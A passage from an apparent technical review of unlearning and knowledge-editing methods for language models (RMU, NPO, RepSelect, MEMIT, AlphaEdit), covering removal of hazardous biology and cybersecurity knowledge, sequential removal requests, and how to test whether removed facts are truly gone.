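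To check that this was not a rare accident, they sampled many answers from the original model and had another language model judge how close each was in meaning to the unwanted one. The answers to which the original model gave the highest probability were the closest, and NPO moved probability towards them. Their remedy, BS-S, samples the model's high-probability answers and adds them to the forget set. This covers restatements of a target, but BS-S doesn't search for the supporting facts from which someone could infer it.

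Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that came with the WMDP benchmark, works on activity inside the network. As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activation. RMU uses these two losses:

forget loss = average of ‖new activation − c × u‖², on forget documents

retain loss = average of ‖new activation − original activation‖², on retained documents

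The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. The direction u is random and stays fixed during training, and c sets how far the activations are pushed in that direction. Text about the unwanted field comes to produce activations that the later layers cannot use, while other text should produce much the same activations as before.

How well RMU works depends heavily on c and on the model. The push may do little if c is badly matched to the size of the model's activations, so a later version, Adaptive RMU, sets c from that size. In Atil and colleagues' tests, ordinary RMU improved the combined score for forgetting and general knowledge on Mistral-7B but left it unchanged on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also cite evidence that RMU can make a model give nonsensical replies, and that others can recover the supposedly removed knowledge.

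Li, Wang and colleagues compared these methods on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model. Every method included a retain loss. Guessing scores 0.25 on each test, so lower scores on the hazardous fields are better, down to 0.25.

| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| RMU | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| BS-S | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| NPO | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
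| Gradient difference | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Every method brought scores in both fields close to the level of guessing, so the methods differ mainly in what else the model lost. Gradient difference and NPO lowered general knowledge scores by about 15 points, and RMU lowered them by 3.

### Different fields need different settings

A developer can pool documents from every field into one forget set or keep a separate loss for each field. Pooling gives the most influence to the field with the most text. Separate losses let the developer choose the balance, and with RMU each field can also have its own random direction and its own multiplier c. Equal multipliers do not necessarily produce equal removal, because the model performs better in some fields than others before unlearning. Zephyr initially scored 39 percentage points above guessing in biology but only 20 in cybersecurity.

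The choice of documents also affects how well unlearning works. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that the standard WMDP documents and Wikipedia text were difficult to use for unlearning, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. A method could reach a low loss on these texts and still fail to remove the knowledge. For example, if the forget set consists of research papers and the retain set of encyclopaedia articles, the model might learn to respond to a paper's style instead of its content. The paper's remedy was to have a language model turn all the texts into questions and answers, so the two sets differed mostly in subject matter.

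Success in one field may also hide failure in another. *SoSBench* (2025) tests whether models give harmful help in six scientific fields. After researchers used RMU on two models to remove material from biology, chemistry and computing, the overall rate of harmful answers fell slightly. Most of the improvement came from biology, and the benefit did not spread to the other fields.

### When gradients conflict

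A gradient has one number for each weight, the rate at which a loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite the gradient. A forget gradient g_f and a retain gradient g_r conflict when g_f · g_r, the sum of the products of their matching numbers, is negative. A small step opposite g_f then improves forgetting but raises the retain loss.

A common remedy is to take out the conflicting part of the forget gradient:

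new g_f = g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

For a model with only two weights, let g_f be (−3, 4) and g_r be (2, 0). Their dot product is −6, so they conflict. The formula changes g_f to (0, 4), so training no longer changes the first weight. Forgetting also slows, because a small step that would have lowered the forget loss by 25 units now lowers it by 16.

The projection protects the retain loss only approximately. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) proves that it removes damage proportional to the step size but leaves damage proportional to the square of the step size. Halving the step size therefore cuts the remaining damage per step to about a quarter, or to about half over a run with twice as many steps. The proof covers only the retained examples.

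*GRU* (2025) brought this technique to language-model unlearning from research on training one model for several tasks. It treats all the weights as a single list, which can hide a conflict in one part of the network. If the product is −3 in one part and +5 in another, the total is +2 and the test triggers no correction. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) therefore checks each part separately. It also changes only the forget gradient, because it prioritizes retention.

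Two forget gradients can also conflict, and it's then less obvious which to prioritise. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) compares updates from separate training runs and finds that those from different domains point in nearly unrelated directions, while an update for retaining a set of facts points partly against the update for forgetting them. This suggests that removing a field conflicts more with keeping harmless related knowledge than with removing another field. But biology and chemistry share more material than two arbitrary domains, so a developer should measure the updates for both before relying on this result. *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (2026) directly studies interference between several tasks, but its experiments use image tasks such as depth estimation.

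### Adding separately trained removals

Instead of one joint run, a developer can make a separate unlearned model for each field and add up the changes:

new weights = original weights + biology change + cybersecurity change

This lets her strengthen, weaken or drop one removal without repeating the others. But each run's retain loss protected the harmless knowledge from only one change, so the combined changes may still damage it.

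Whether two changes interfere depends on which inputs they respond to. If the biology change alters a layer's output only for activations that cybersecurity text never produces, adding it doesn't affect the cybersecurity removal. *Unmerge* (2026) measures interference by multiplying one change's matrix by the transpose of the other's. The product is zero when the two changes respond to orthogonal input directions. Following a similar idea, *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning* groups similar changes, merges each group, and then adds the merged groups together.

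Another approach trains a model to be better at the unwanted material, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original weights. *NegMerge* (2024) notes that the results depend heavily on the training settings. It therefore trains several models with different settings and subtracts only the weight changes that have the same direction in all of them. For hazardous knowledge, the developer would have to build models that are temporarily more dangerous, which is a reason to keep tight control of their weights.

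The clearest success with adding changes involves refusals. *MLUBench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, describes adding five separately trained refusal updates one after another with no sign that they damaged each other. In a 13-billion-weight model, general ability fell by no more than 0.25 points on any of four tests. The paper attributes this to every update teaching the same behaviour, refusal. Updates that remove different facts have no such common aim, so this result offers little evidence about removal.

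### Is a joint run better than separate ones?

Few experiments compare sequential and combined removal on the same model. The closest is *GRAIL* (2025), which removed private information and copyrighted text from Llama-2-7B-chat. Removing one after the other, in either order, damaged both forgetting and retention in whichever domain was not being processed. Removing both in one run worked well for copyright but caused a large loss of private-domain knowledge that the model should have kept.

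GRAIL also removes both domains together, but it adjusts for weights that matter to more than one goal. For privacy, the full version scored 90.72 percent on unlearning and 85.34 percent on retention. For copyright, it scored 98.75 and 93.87 percent. Switching off one of its two adjustments for overlap raised privacy unlearning to 94.62 percent but lowered privacy retention to 72.84 percent. These results favour handling the domains together, provided the method accounts for what they share. However, they come from one older model and two domains that have little to do with weapons or computer attacks.

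Some indirect support comes from research on teaching models rather than making them forget. *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* (2026) reports that merging five updates, each trained on a separate domain, gave worse results than training a single update on all five domains. Unlearning may behave differently, since it has to remove knowledge without otherwise damaging the model.

The main studies of hazardous fields don't yet compare removing several fields together with removing each one separately. Some researchers remove biology and cybersecurity in separate runs. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), each field has its own forget set and a retain set of harmless text on the same subject. Li, Wang and colleagues report one general-knowledge score per method and no separate runs, so readers can't tell from their figures what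 joint removal gained or lost.

### Protecting harmless neighbours with a projection

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to keep harmless uses of a subject out of the update's reach. The method runs harmless requests through the model and records the activations entering certain layers. It then finds a small set of directions that accounts for 95 percent of their strength, on average, and removes those directions from whatever the update receives:

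new output = W h + ΔW P h

W is the layer's original weight matrix, h is the activation, ΔW is the update, and P deletes the protected directions. If an activation lies entirely within those directions, P h is zero and the layer's output can't change. In an invented bakery example where each activation has two numbers, harmless questions about bread produce activations whose second number is zero, and a hazardous request for the secret loaf produces (3, 2). P turns this into (0, 2), so the update acts only on the 2. By design, the update therefore doesn't affect anything the hazardous request shares with the harmless ones.

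This would fail if harmless activations filled the whole space. Ronchetti found that in the last quarter of the layers they took up only 8 percent of the available directions on average. But he measured this with 100 requests, and elsewhere in the network the share grew as he added more requests.

He tested two versions on four open-weight models with 3 or 4 billion weights. The trained version uses gradient ascent on WMDP's cybersecurity documents, with a cap on how far the loss can fall. The other calculates the main directions of the hazardous activations and subtracts them in one step, without training. The harmless requests and the harmful test requests came from ConceptGuard, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones.

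With the trained version, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B answered fell from 22.5 to 3.9 percent, but Gemma-3-4B's share fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 percent. There was almost no effect on SmolLM3-3B, which already rarely refused anything. Ronchetti's explanation is that making technical answers less probable makes refusal more likely only if the model already had some tendency to refuse.

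The results on knowledge are much weaker. On Qwen, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 49.3 to 48.0 percent. On Granite-4.2-3B, it fell from 38.4 to 28.1 percent, but accuracy on general knowledge also fell, from 52.4 to 32.3 percent. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and does not erase the facts.

He didn't compare the method with RMU or NPO. His only trained comparison was the same gradient ascent without the projection, which also left Qwen's willingness to answer harmless requests unchanged. The willingness score measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct. ConceptGuard's harmless requests also cover subjects such as persuasive writing, so protecting them may do little for a security specialist. A fairer test would protect harmless cybersecurity text and then measure whether the model still answers questions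 about it correctly.

### Removing what is specific to the forget set

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) look for shared knowledge in the forget set itself. They found that the model's activations on this text vary most along directions that correspond to common words and broad terms for the field. In the bakery, these would be words like "the", "flour" and "oven", while details such as the exact proportions of the secret loaf would show up in directions with less variation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions in the biology forget set also accounted for 36 percent of the variation in activations on harmless text.

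Ordinary unlearning concentrates on these shared directions, which could explain why it usually damages harmless knowledge and is easily reversed by retraining the model on related text, which changes the same directions. Within the directions the researchers analysed, the strongest 50 accounted for 34 percent of the update in simulated retraining by an attacker, 33 to 41 percent in the baseline methods, and about 6 percent in RepSelect.

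RepSelect works in four steps:

1. Train a small temporary addition to the model on the forget set, to bring out behaviour that it might otherwise suppress.
2. Go through the forget set once and add up the gradients without applying them.
3. Find the 512 strongest directions in the total and shrink each in proportion to its strength, so that a direction ten times as strong as the weakest of them keeps a tenth of its size.
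4. Apply the result as a single change to the original weights and discard the temporary addition.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The forget sets covered biology, cybersecurity, facts about real people, abusive text about animals, and flattery. Every method had to stop once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by a fixed small amount, and an attacker then retrained the model on related material. In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods, including NPO and RMU, with a median of 10 times.

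Those multiples are large partly because the other methods achieved so little. On Llama, NPO and RMU hardly reduced the probability of the biology answers before reaching the limit, and dividing by a small reduction gives a large ratio. RepSelect's absolute result is still strong. It lowered that probability to 0.017, and retraining raised it only to 0.033. General knowledge stayed within 1 to 2 percent of the original.

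RepSelect changes only the network's MLP layers, where researchers think most factual associations sit, whereas Ronchetti changed attention layers near the end of the network. This may be why RepSelect affected knowledge and his method mostly affected refusals, but separating the effect of the layers from that of the methods would require trying both methods on the same layers. Sondej and colleagues leave attention layers and much larger forget sets for later work. They also removed each forget set separately, so they don't show whether biology and cybersecurity knowledge can be removed together within the same limit on damage. They now recommend a version that finds the strongest directions in harmless text instead. It did better in their follow-up tests, but the main results don't use it.

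### Knowledge and toxic language

A developer may want to remove a tendency, such as producing abusive text, along with a body of knowledge. Atil and colleagues argue that the two need different forget losses. For hazardous knowledge, they modified RMU to compare only the directions of activations and let the program learn the balance between forgetting and retaining.

The same approach reduced toxic output by only 2 to 3 percent. They therefore trained a simple classifier at each of several layers to find the direction that best distinguishes toxic text, and used this loss:

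forget loss = sum over layers of (activation · toxicity direction)²

It reaches zero when the activations have no component along any of the toxicity directions. These directions differ a good deal between layers, so the main experiments changed nine layers spread through the network. Toxic output fell by 6 to 24 percent.

The researchers multiply forgetting by retained general knowledge to get a single score from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

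| Model | Hazardous knowledge: original | RMU | New loss | Toxicity: original | RMU | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

An unmodified model already scores around 0.3, so several of these gains are small. The zero for Llama means its general knowledge fell to about the level of guessing, which is a serious failure for a method promoted for finding the right balance automatically.

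RepSelect complicates the argument because it used one procedure for both knowledge and tendencies and beat the other methods on each. However, leaving out the temporary addition reduced the gain on flattery, animal abuse and facts about real people by 14 to 66 percent, while it made no difference on WMDP. Models readily produce their WMDP knowledge but usually don't produce abusive text, so a developer may have to elicit the tendency before training can remove it.

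Atil and colleagues tested only small models and report removing toxicity and removing knowledge as separate experiments. A developer who wants both would have to add the two kinds of forget loss together, and the toxicity loss changes layers throughout the network, including some that the knowledge loss may depend on.

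## How many separate facts are edited, and does the order matter?

RMU and similar methods start from sample documents. A developer who can list the unwanted facts one by one can instead use an editing method, which calculates the change to the weights directly. The calculation treats a layer of the model as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a matching input. In such a memory, the order in which the developer removes the facts can affect the result.

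### A layer as a memory

Each layer of a language model contains a block, known as the MLP, with two main weight matrices. When the model reads a prompt about Napoleon, the first matrix helps turn its internal representation of his name into a list of numbers, the key. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key k to give another list of numbers, the value v:

v = Wk

The model adds this value to its representation of the text, and later layers use the result to produce an answer such as "Ajaccio".

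In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked for the layers involved in recalling facts in GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. They took 501 true statements that the model completed correctly, added noise to its representation of each subject's name, and then restored internal states to see which ones brought back the right answer. The results pointed to the MLPs in layers 3 to 8.

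Because the multiplication is linear, similar keys give similar values. The smallest change to W that alters the value for one key also alters the value for every other key, except those at right angles to that key.

### Two facts and two orders

Suppose a layer has only two weights and records whether a bakery's products contain sesame. A value of 1 means yes, 0 means the model has no information, and a negative value leans towards no. The loaf's key is (1, 0) and the roll's is (0.6, 0.8). With weights (1, 0.5), the loaf's value is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and the roll's is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.

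The developer erases the fact about the loaf by making the smallest change to the weights that brings its value to 0. This lowers the first weight from 1 to 0, which also cuts the roll's value to 0.4. She then erases the fact about the roll by subtracting 0.4 times the roll's key from the weights. This brings the roll's value to 0 but moves the loaf's from 0 to −0.24.

| Operation | Weights afterwards | Loaf | Roll |
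|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Erase loaf | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Erase loaf, then roll | (−0.24, 0.18) | −0.24 | 0 |
| Erase roll | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Erase roll, then loaf | (0, −0.3) | 0 | −0.24 |
| Erase both jointly | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The two orders leave different weights, and in each the second removal spoils the first. Calculating both removals together gives weights that produce 0 for both keys at once.

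The interference comes from the angle between the keys. Both keys have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, so changing one value by 1 changes the other by 0.6. The two facts are logically independent, since sesame in the loaf implies nothing about the roll. The order of contractions can also matter in belief-change theory, but there it matters because some beliefs imply others.

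Joint removal also damages other knowledge here. Weights of (0, 0) give 0 for every key, so they erase whatever the layer recorded about a bun with key (0, 1), whose value was originally 0.5. A real layer has keys with thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to change some facts without affecting others, but it also stores far more facts that an editing method has to protect.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

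Meng and colleagues' method, MEMIT, calculates one change for a whole list of edits. Let K₀ hold the keys that the layer already uses and M₀ their values, and let K₁ and M₁ hold the keys and new values for the edits. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − M₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − M₁‖²

The left-hand term is the error on old knowledge and the right-hand term is the error on the edits. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit to the old pairs. Under that assumption, the old values drop out of the solution:

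Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here R = M₁ − WK₁ is the difference between the new values and the layer's present ones, and C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ measures how strongly the existing keys point in each direction. The inverse keeps changes small in directions where the existing keys are strong. Nobody can list everything a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C₀ by running sample text through the layer. They then multiply the estimate by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect old knowledge.

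MEMIT preserves old knowledge on average, allowing some error in both old facts and edits. It spreads each edit over several layers, starting with the lowest, and recalculates the keys after each change because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, impose a stricter condition. Their method uses the same kind of projection as Ronchetti's. It multiplies the change by a matrix P with PK₀ = 0, so the values for the protected keys can't move, however large the edit. The method then minimises

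‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

V₁ holds the new values, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new edits, the second keeps the change small, and the third penalizes disturbing earlier edits. The projection strictly protects old knowledge, but only the penalty protects earlier edits.

Suppose the bakery's developer wants to erase the fact about the roll and protect the one about the bun. Protecting the bun's key fixes the second weight at 0.5, so she has to lower the first weight from 1 to −0.67. The bun keeps its value, but the loaf's falls to −0.67 because she didn't protect it. If she protected the loaf as well, she couldn't change either weight, and the fact about the roll would stay.

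This problem is milder in real layers. Fang and colleagues took the protected keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Since hardly any direction is completely unused, they also treated barely used directions as free. The guarantee is therefore approximate and covers only the sampled facts. Removal is harder because the target is itself old knowledge. If its key lies wholly within the protected directions, the projection prevents its removal, so the developer has to keep such keys out of the sample.

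### What an edit can remove

To remove a fact by editing, the developer chooses a neutral replacement answer such as "unknown". MEMIT searches for an internal state that makes the model give this answer when asked about the fact, then changes the weights so that the subject's key leads to that state. Xu and colleagues accept an edit as evidence of removal only to the extent that someone tests whether the old fact still influences the model.

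The usual measure of a successful edit is much weaker than such a test. On CounterFact, a set of 21,919 facts whose true answers researchers try to replace with false ones, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. A model that gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.41 and "Paris" 0.40 would pass. That may be acceptable for a correction, but not for removal, because anyone who sampled a few answers would soon recover the fact.

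MEMIT edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. Removing Napoleon's birthplace would therefore take one edit for questions about Napoleon and another for questions about who was born in Ajaccio. Editing a fact may also leave the facts that follow from it unchanged. Meng and colleagues say their method doesn't cover mathematical or procedural knowledge, which rules out many of the capabilities a safety team would want to remove.

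Removing several facts about one subject together causes a further problem. MEMIT calculates the key from the subject's name alone, so Napoleon's birthplace and his mother's name have the same key. If the developer wants the answer "unknown" to both questions, the search may produce two different values for that key. The layer can return only one value, and the least-squares solution approximates the average of the two, which may not produce "unknown" for either question.

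### Long runs of edits

The original case for editing facts jointly came from a test with 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J. Meng and colleagues made the edits all at once with MEMIT, and one after another with ROME, an earlier method that edits a single fact. The new answer became more probable than the true one for 98.9 percent of the edits with MEMIT and 50.2 percent with ROME. On questions about similar subjects, where the true answer should remain more probable, the success rate fell from 83.5 percent to 73.7 percent with MEMIT and 50.2 percent with ROME. ROME's performance began to decline at just 32 edits. But MEMIT spreads its changes over six layers and ROME changes one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint editing.

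MEMIT also deteriorates when a developer applies it repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes GPT-J steadily losing earlier edits and neighbouring facts as researchers worked through 2,000 examples, although MEMIT lost just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, in batches of 100. MEMIT succeeded on 65.7 percent of them and AlphaEdit on 98.9 percent. By then, the older methods had nearly destroyed the model's general ability, but AlphaEdit preserved it up to 3,000 edits. Despite its guarantee, AlphaEdit's score on neighbouring facts still fell substantially, from 89.5 to 67.9 percent.

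Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same success rates as the original paper, then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance held steady up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Long runs also damaged the models' refusal behaviour, so a developer who edits out hazardous facts could weaken another safeguard. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, 91.7 percent of edits succeeded, but the score on neighbouring facts fell from 85.1 to 60.0 percent.

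The number of edits can be misleading, because 2,000 edits in batches of 100 require only 20 updates. When Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made one edit per update in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, AlphaEdit broke down on the same 8-billion-weight Llama after about 2,000 edits. Batching seems to account for some of the stability in the earlier results.

According to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), models break down under repeated edits because the edits distort the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, and general ability depends on those directions. The remedy is to filter out the parts of each edit that would disturb them. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that methods that keep working through many edits share a normalisation step, which keeps successive updates small and nearly at right angles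 to one another. Without this step, performance collapses at once.

Some recent methods hold up over many more edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that its method still gave the edited answer in 92 percent of cases after 7,000 edits to Llama 3 and 87 percent after 15,000, while AlphaEdit did so in 2 percent at both lengths. *HiEdit* (2026) describes runs of 20,000 edits in which the program picks different layers for different facts, but it compares early and late edits only through selected examples. In the MEMOIR tests, GRACE retained 99 percent of 15,000 edits but got only 28 percent of rephrased questions right. GRACE is a poor choice for removal because it keeps its edits outside the original weights, so someone with a copy of the model could discard the added part and recover every fact.

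### Making successive edits equal a joint one

Liu and colleagues show that, for a single layer, a developer can make edits one at a time and get exactly the same weights as a joint calculation. In the bakery example, erasing the loaf first leaves weights of (0, 0.5) and a value of 0.4 for the roll. To erase the roll without changing the loaf's value, the developer can change only the second weight, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 gives (0, 0), the joint answer. Erasing the roll first and then the loaf gives the same weights.

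This requires a record of earlier edits, but not a growing list of them. The developer keeps one square matrix, A, which starts as the summary of old knowledge and gains a term for each edited key. If Δ is the total change so far, the next edit, with key k, makes it

Δ + (r − Δk) kᵀ A⁻¹

when new and old knowledge have equal weight in the calculation and A already includes k. Here r is the change in value that the edit would need in the original model, and Δk is the change that earlier edits have already made to this key's value. In the bakery, erasing the loaf has already taken 0.6 off the roll's value, so only 0.4 remains to remove. A rule that still subtracted the full 1 would push the roll to −0.6.

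Liu and colleagues also compare upper limits on how far the weights can drift. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits. If the method protects earlier keys but leaves out the correction Δk, the limit grows with the logarithm of that number, reaching about ten times its starting size by 10,000 edits. With the correction, the limit stays constant. These results assume that the keys and the required changes stay within fixed bounds, an assumption that fails once a model is close to collapse.

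The method was tested with 10,000 single edits on several models. These results are for Qwen3-8B with MEMIT's objective on CounterFact. Unrelated answers are those that should have stayed the same.

| Edits | New answer given | Given when rephrased | Unrelated answers kept | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
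| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The method lets the model take more edits in a row, with little change in its general knowledge. The results in the middle columns are more worrying for removal. After 1,000 edits, about half of the rephrased questions didn't produce the new answer, and the score for unrelated answers was very low throughout. Results were better on a question-answering set called ZsRE, where the method still got 84.5 percent of rephrased questions right after 10,000 edits.

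The exact equality also has practical limits. Rounding errors build up over thousands of updates. After 10,000 edits, one way of doing the arithmetic reached only 81.2 percent success, against 91.3 percent for a joint calculation, though another way matched the joint result. The guarantee fails when a change in one layer alters the keys in the next, as in MEMIT's usual form. The developer must also keep the original weights, because the method calculates every key and every required change from them.

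### Unlearning requests that arrive one after another

No comparable formula exists for gradient ascent or NPO, which train the model over many small steps. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested repeated use of such methods in *MUSE*. They trained Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on BBC news articles, then split 3.3 million tokens of those articles into four removal requests of about 0.8 million each. They applied gradient ascent and NPO to each request in turn, with and without a term to protect other articles.

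After a single unlearning request, the model's score on questions about the articles it was supposed to keep fell from 55.2 to 45.4 with the best of these methods, and to 0 with plain gradient ascent and plain NPO. The scores tended to fall further with each new request. They also fell when Lee and colleagues enlarged a single forget set, and were lowest at the full 3.3 million tokens, so combining the requests doesn't avoid the loss either.

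Part of the damage may come from using too small a retain set. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reran the four-request test with a larger body of general text as the retain set, and both methods tested, one of them a form of NPO, kept the model useful throughout. The original test didn't specify when to stop training on each request, so the two experiments may also differ in how long they trained on each one.

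Longer sequences of removals are harder. *FIT to Forget* (2026) reports that gradient ascent did little harm to Llama-3-8B in a single removal, but accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set dropped quickly within 25 successive requests. When both fall together, the model is probably losing general ability. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, reports that each step often reduces the model's usefulness by well over 3 percent. Even a 3 percent loss at each of 20 steps would leave only about 54 percent of the original usefulness.

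Successive removals can do more damage than the same removals made separately. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares a chain of requests with separate runs that each start from the original model, adjusted to forget a similar amount. The chain reduced the model's usefulness more, and the gap widened with each request. One reason is that requests often resemble each other, so the model has already partly forgotten what the later ones target, and training at full strength then removes too much. This can happen with NPO if the developer uses the latest model as the reference for each new request, because training then pushes down already improbable answers at full strength again.

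Newer methods reduce the loss. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) adjusts each update so that, to a first approximation, it doesn't undo earlier removals. This doesn't require the earlier data, and the adjusted methods forgot as much as the originals while keeping the model more useful. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), researchers removed up to 90 percent of a set of invented authors, one group at a time, and performance declined much more slowly with their method than with the alternatives. Each removal left fewer authors for the retain set, so protection became harder as the damage accumulated.

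The failures described above appeared after tens of requests or hundreds of edits, so tests on short sequences provide little evidence about them. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), for example, calls editing robust because accuracy on the first of five edited facts fell only from 55.0 to 53.5 percent.

### When requests can't wait

A developer preparing a model for release can usually list the hazardous facts and remove them together, but can't do this with requests that arrive later. Lee and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks a company to remove her data, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. If the law allows 30 days for each request, the company has to deal with Alice's before Bob makes his.

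Within such a deadline, the company can still collect requests and handle them in rounds. *ICCU* (2026) recommends this, and adds that the model's final behaviour shouldn't depend on the order the requests arrived in. If the company controls access to the model, it can use filters to block the unwanted answers until the next round.

*SoK* also describes returning to the original model in each round and unlearning everything requested so far. Each round then removes all the items jointly, so the order doesn't matter and damage from earlier rounds doesn't carry over. The developer can also reconsider which supporting facts to remove, as in the earlier example with p, q and r. However, the work grows quickly. With the same number of requests each month, restarting every month for a year means processing 78 months' worth of requests instead of 12.

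Starting again from the original model also means keeping that model and the full list of what to remove. For hazardous knowledge, this is a security risk the developer can manage by restricting access. It is harder to justify to Alice, who asked the company to delete her data, because the company would still have a model trained on it. If the company can't keep the original, it has to continue from the latest version and rely on methods that protect earlier removals. With open weights, neither approach changes copies already downloaded, so the developer has to remove everything on the list before release.

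## How can one tell whether the items are gone, and what went with them?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to check whether the removal worked. Suppose she has tried to remove one fact from a bakery's model, that the secret loaf contains rye. She can ask the model what is in the loaf, then ask again in other words or another language. Even if the model never mentions rye, the fact may still be in the weights, and later training could make it usable again. She also has to check what the model still knows about the bakery's other bread.

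| What the developer wants to know | Usual measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model still answer directly? | Accuracy on questions about the targets | Answers that a different wording would bring out |
| Does it answer a reworded or translated question? | Accuracy on other wordings, formats and languages | Wordings nobody tried, and knowledge that no prompt happens to reach |
| Is the knowledge still in the weights? | Whether some targets return after the model relearns others | Facts that unlearning has hidden separately from one another |
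| Did harmless knowledge nearby survive? | Accuracy on closely related subjects | Losses in subjects nobody tested |

### Direct questions

A multiple-choice score near the guessing level of 25 percent shows that the model no longer picks the right answers more often than chance, but lost knowledge is only one possible reason. A model that retains all the tested knowledge but always replies "A" would also score about 25 percent, and so would one that can no longer handle the question format. A score far below 25 percent suggests that some of the knowledge remains, because a model can't avoid the right answer that consistently without some information about what it is.

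An average score can also hide targets that the model still knows. If a model knows 4 of 100 targets and guesses the rest, its expected score is 28 percent, which is 3 points above chance. Luck could easily account for that difference, but the removal has failed because package contraction requires every target to go. The forgetting score that Wang and colleagues used for DUMIC is also an average. A developer needs separate results for each target, preferably from several questions about it.

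### Other wordings and other languages

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that unlearning depends on the form of the training examples and often fails to carry over to other wordings or kinds of task. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found a similar pattern with gradient difference, which worked best when the forget set and the test used the same multiple-choice format. RMU did better when the forget set covered related material but not necessarily the facts in the test.

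Changing the rest of the prompt can matter as much as changing the question. In one of Sondej and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, NPO reduced the score for hazardous biology to 0.139, but with a different prompt the score was 0.511, close to the original model's 0.517. RepSelect, their own method, kept it at 0.001.

The evidence on translation is more indirect. Sondej and colleagues calculated the change to the weights that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" in a small Llama model, then compared it with the changes for other sentences. The overlap was about half for the German and Spanish versions, weak for the Russian and Portuguese ones, and 84 percent for a fact about another capital, Madrid. Unlearning the English sentence might therefore damage what the model knows about Madrid more than the same fact about Paris in Russian. But this calculation covers one fact, and the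 researchers didn't unlearn it and then question the model in each language.

### Is the knowledge still in the weights?

Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949, and a developer had trained a model and unlearned the year in the same way. If nobody could tell from the resulting weights which of the two years was true, unlearning has removed the fact. In symbols, the condition is

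I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ is the original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one variable doesn't help you predict the other.

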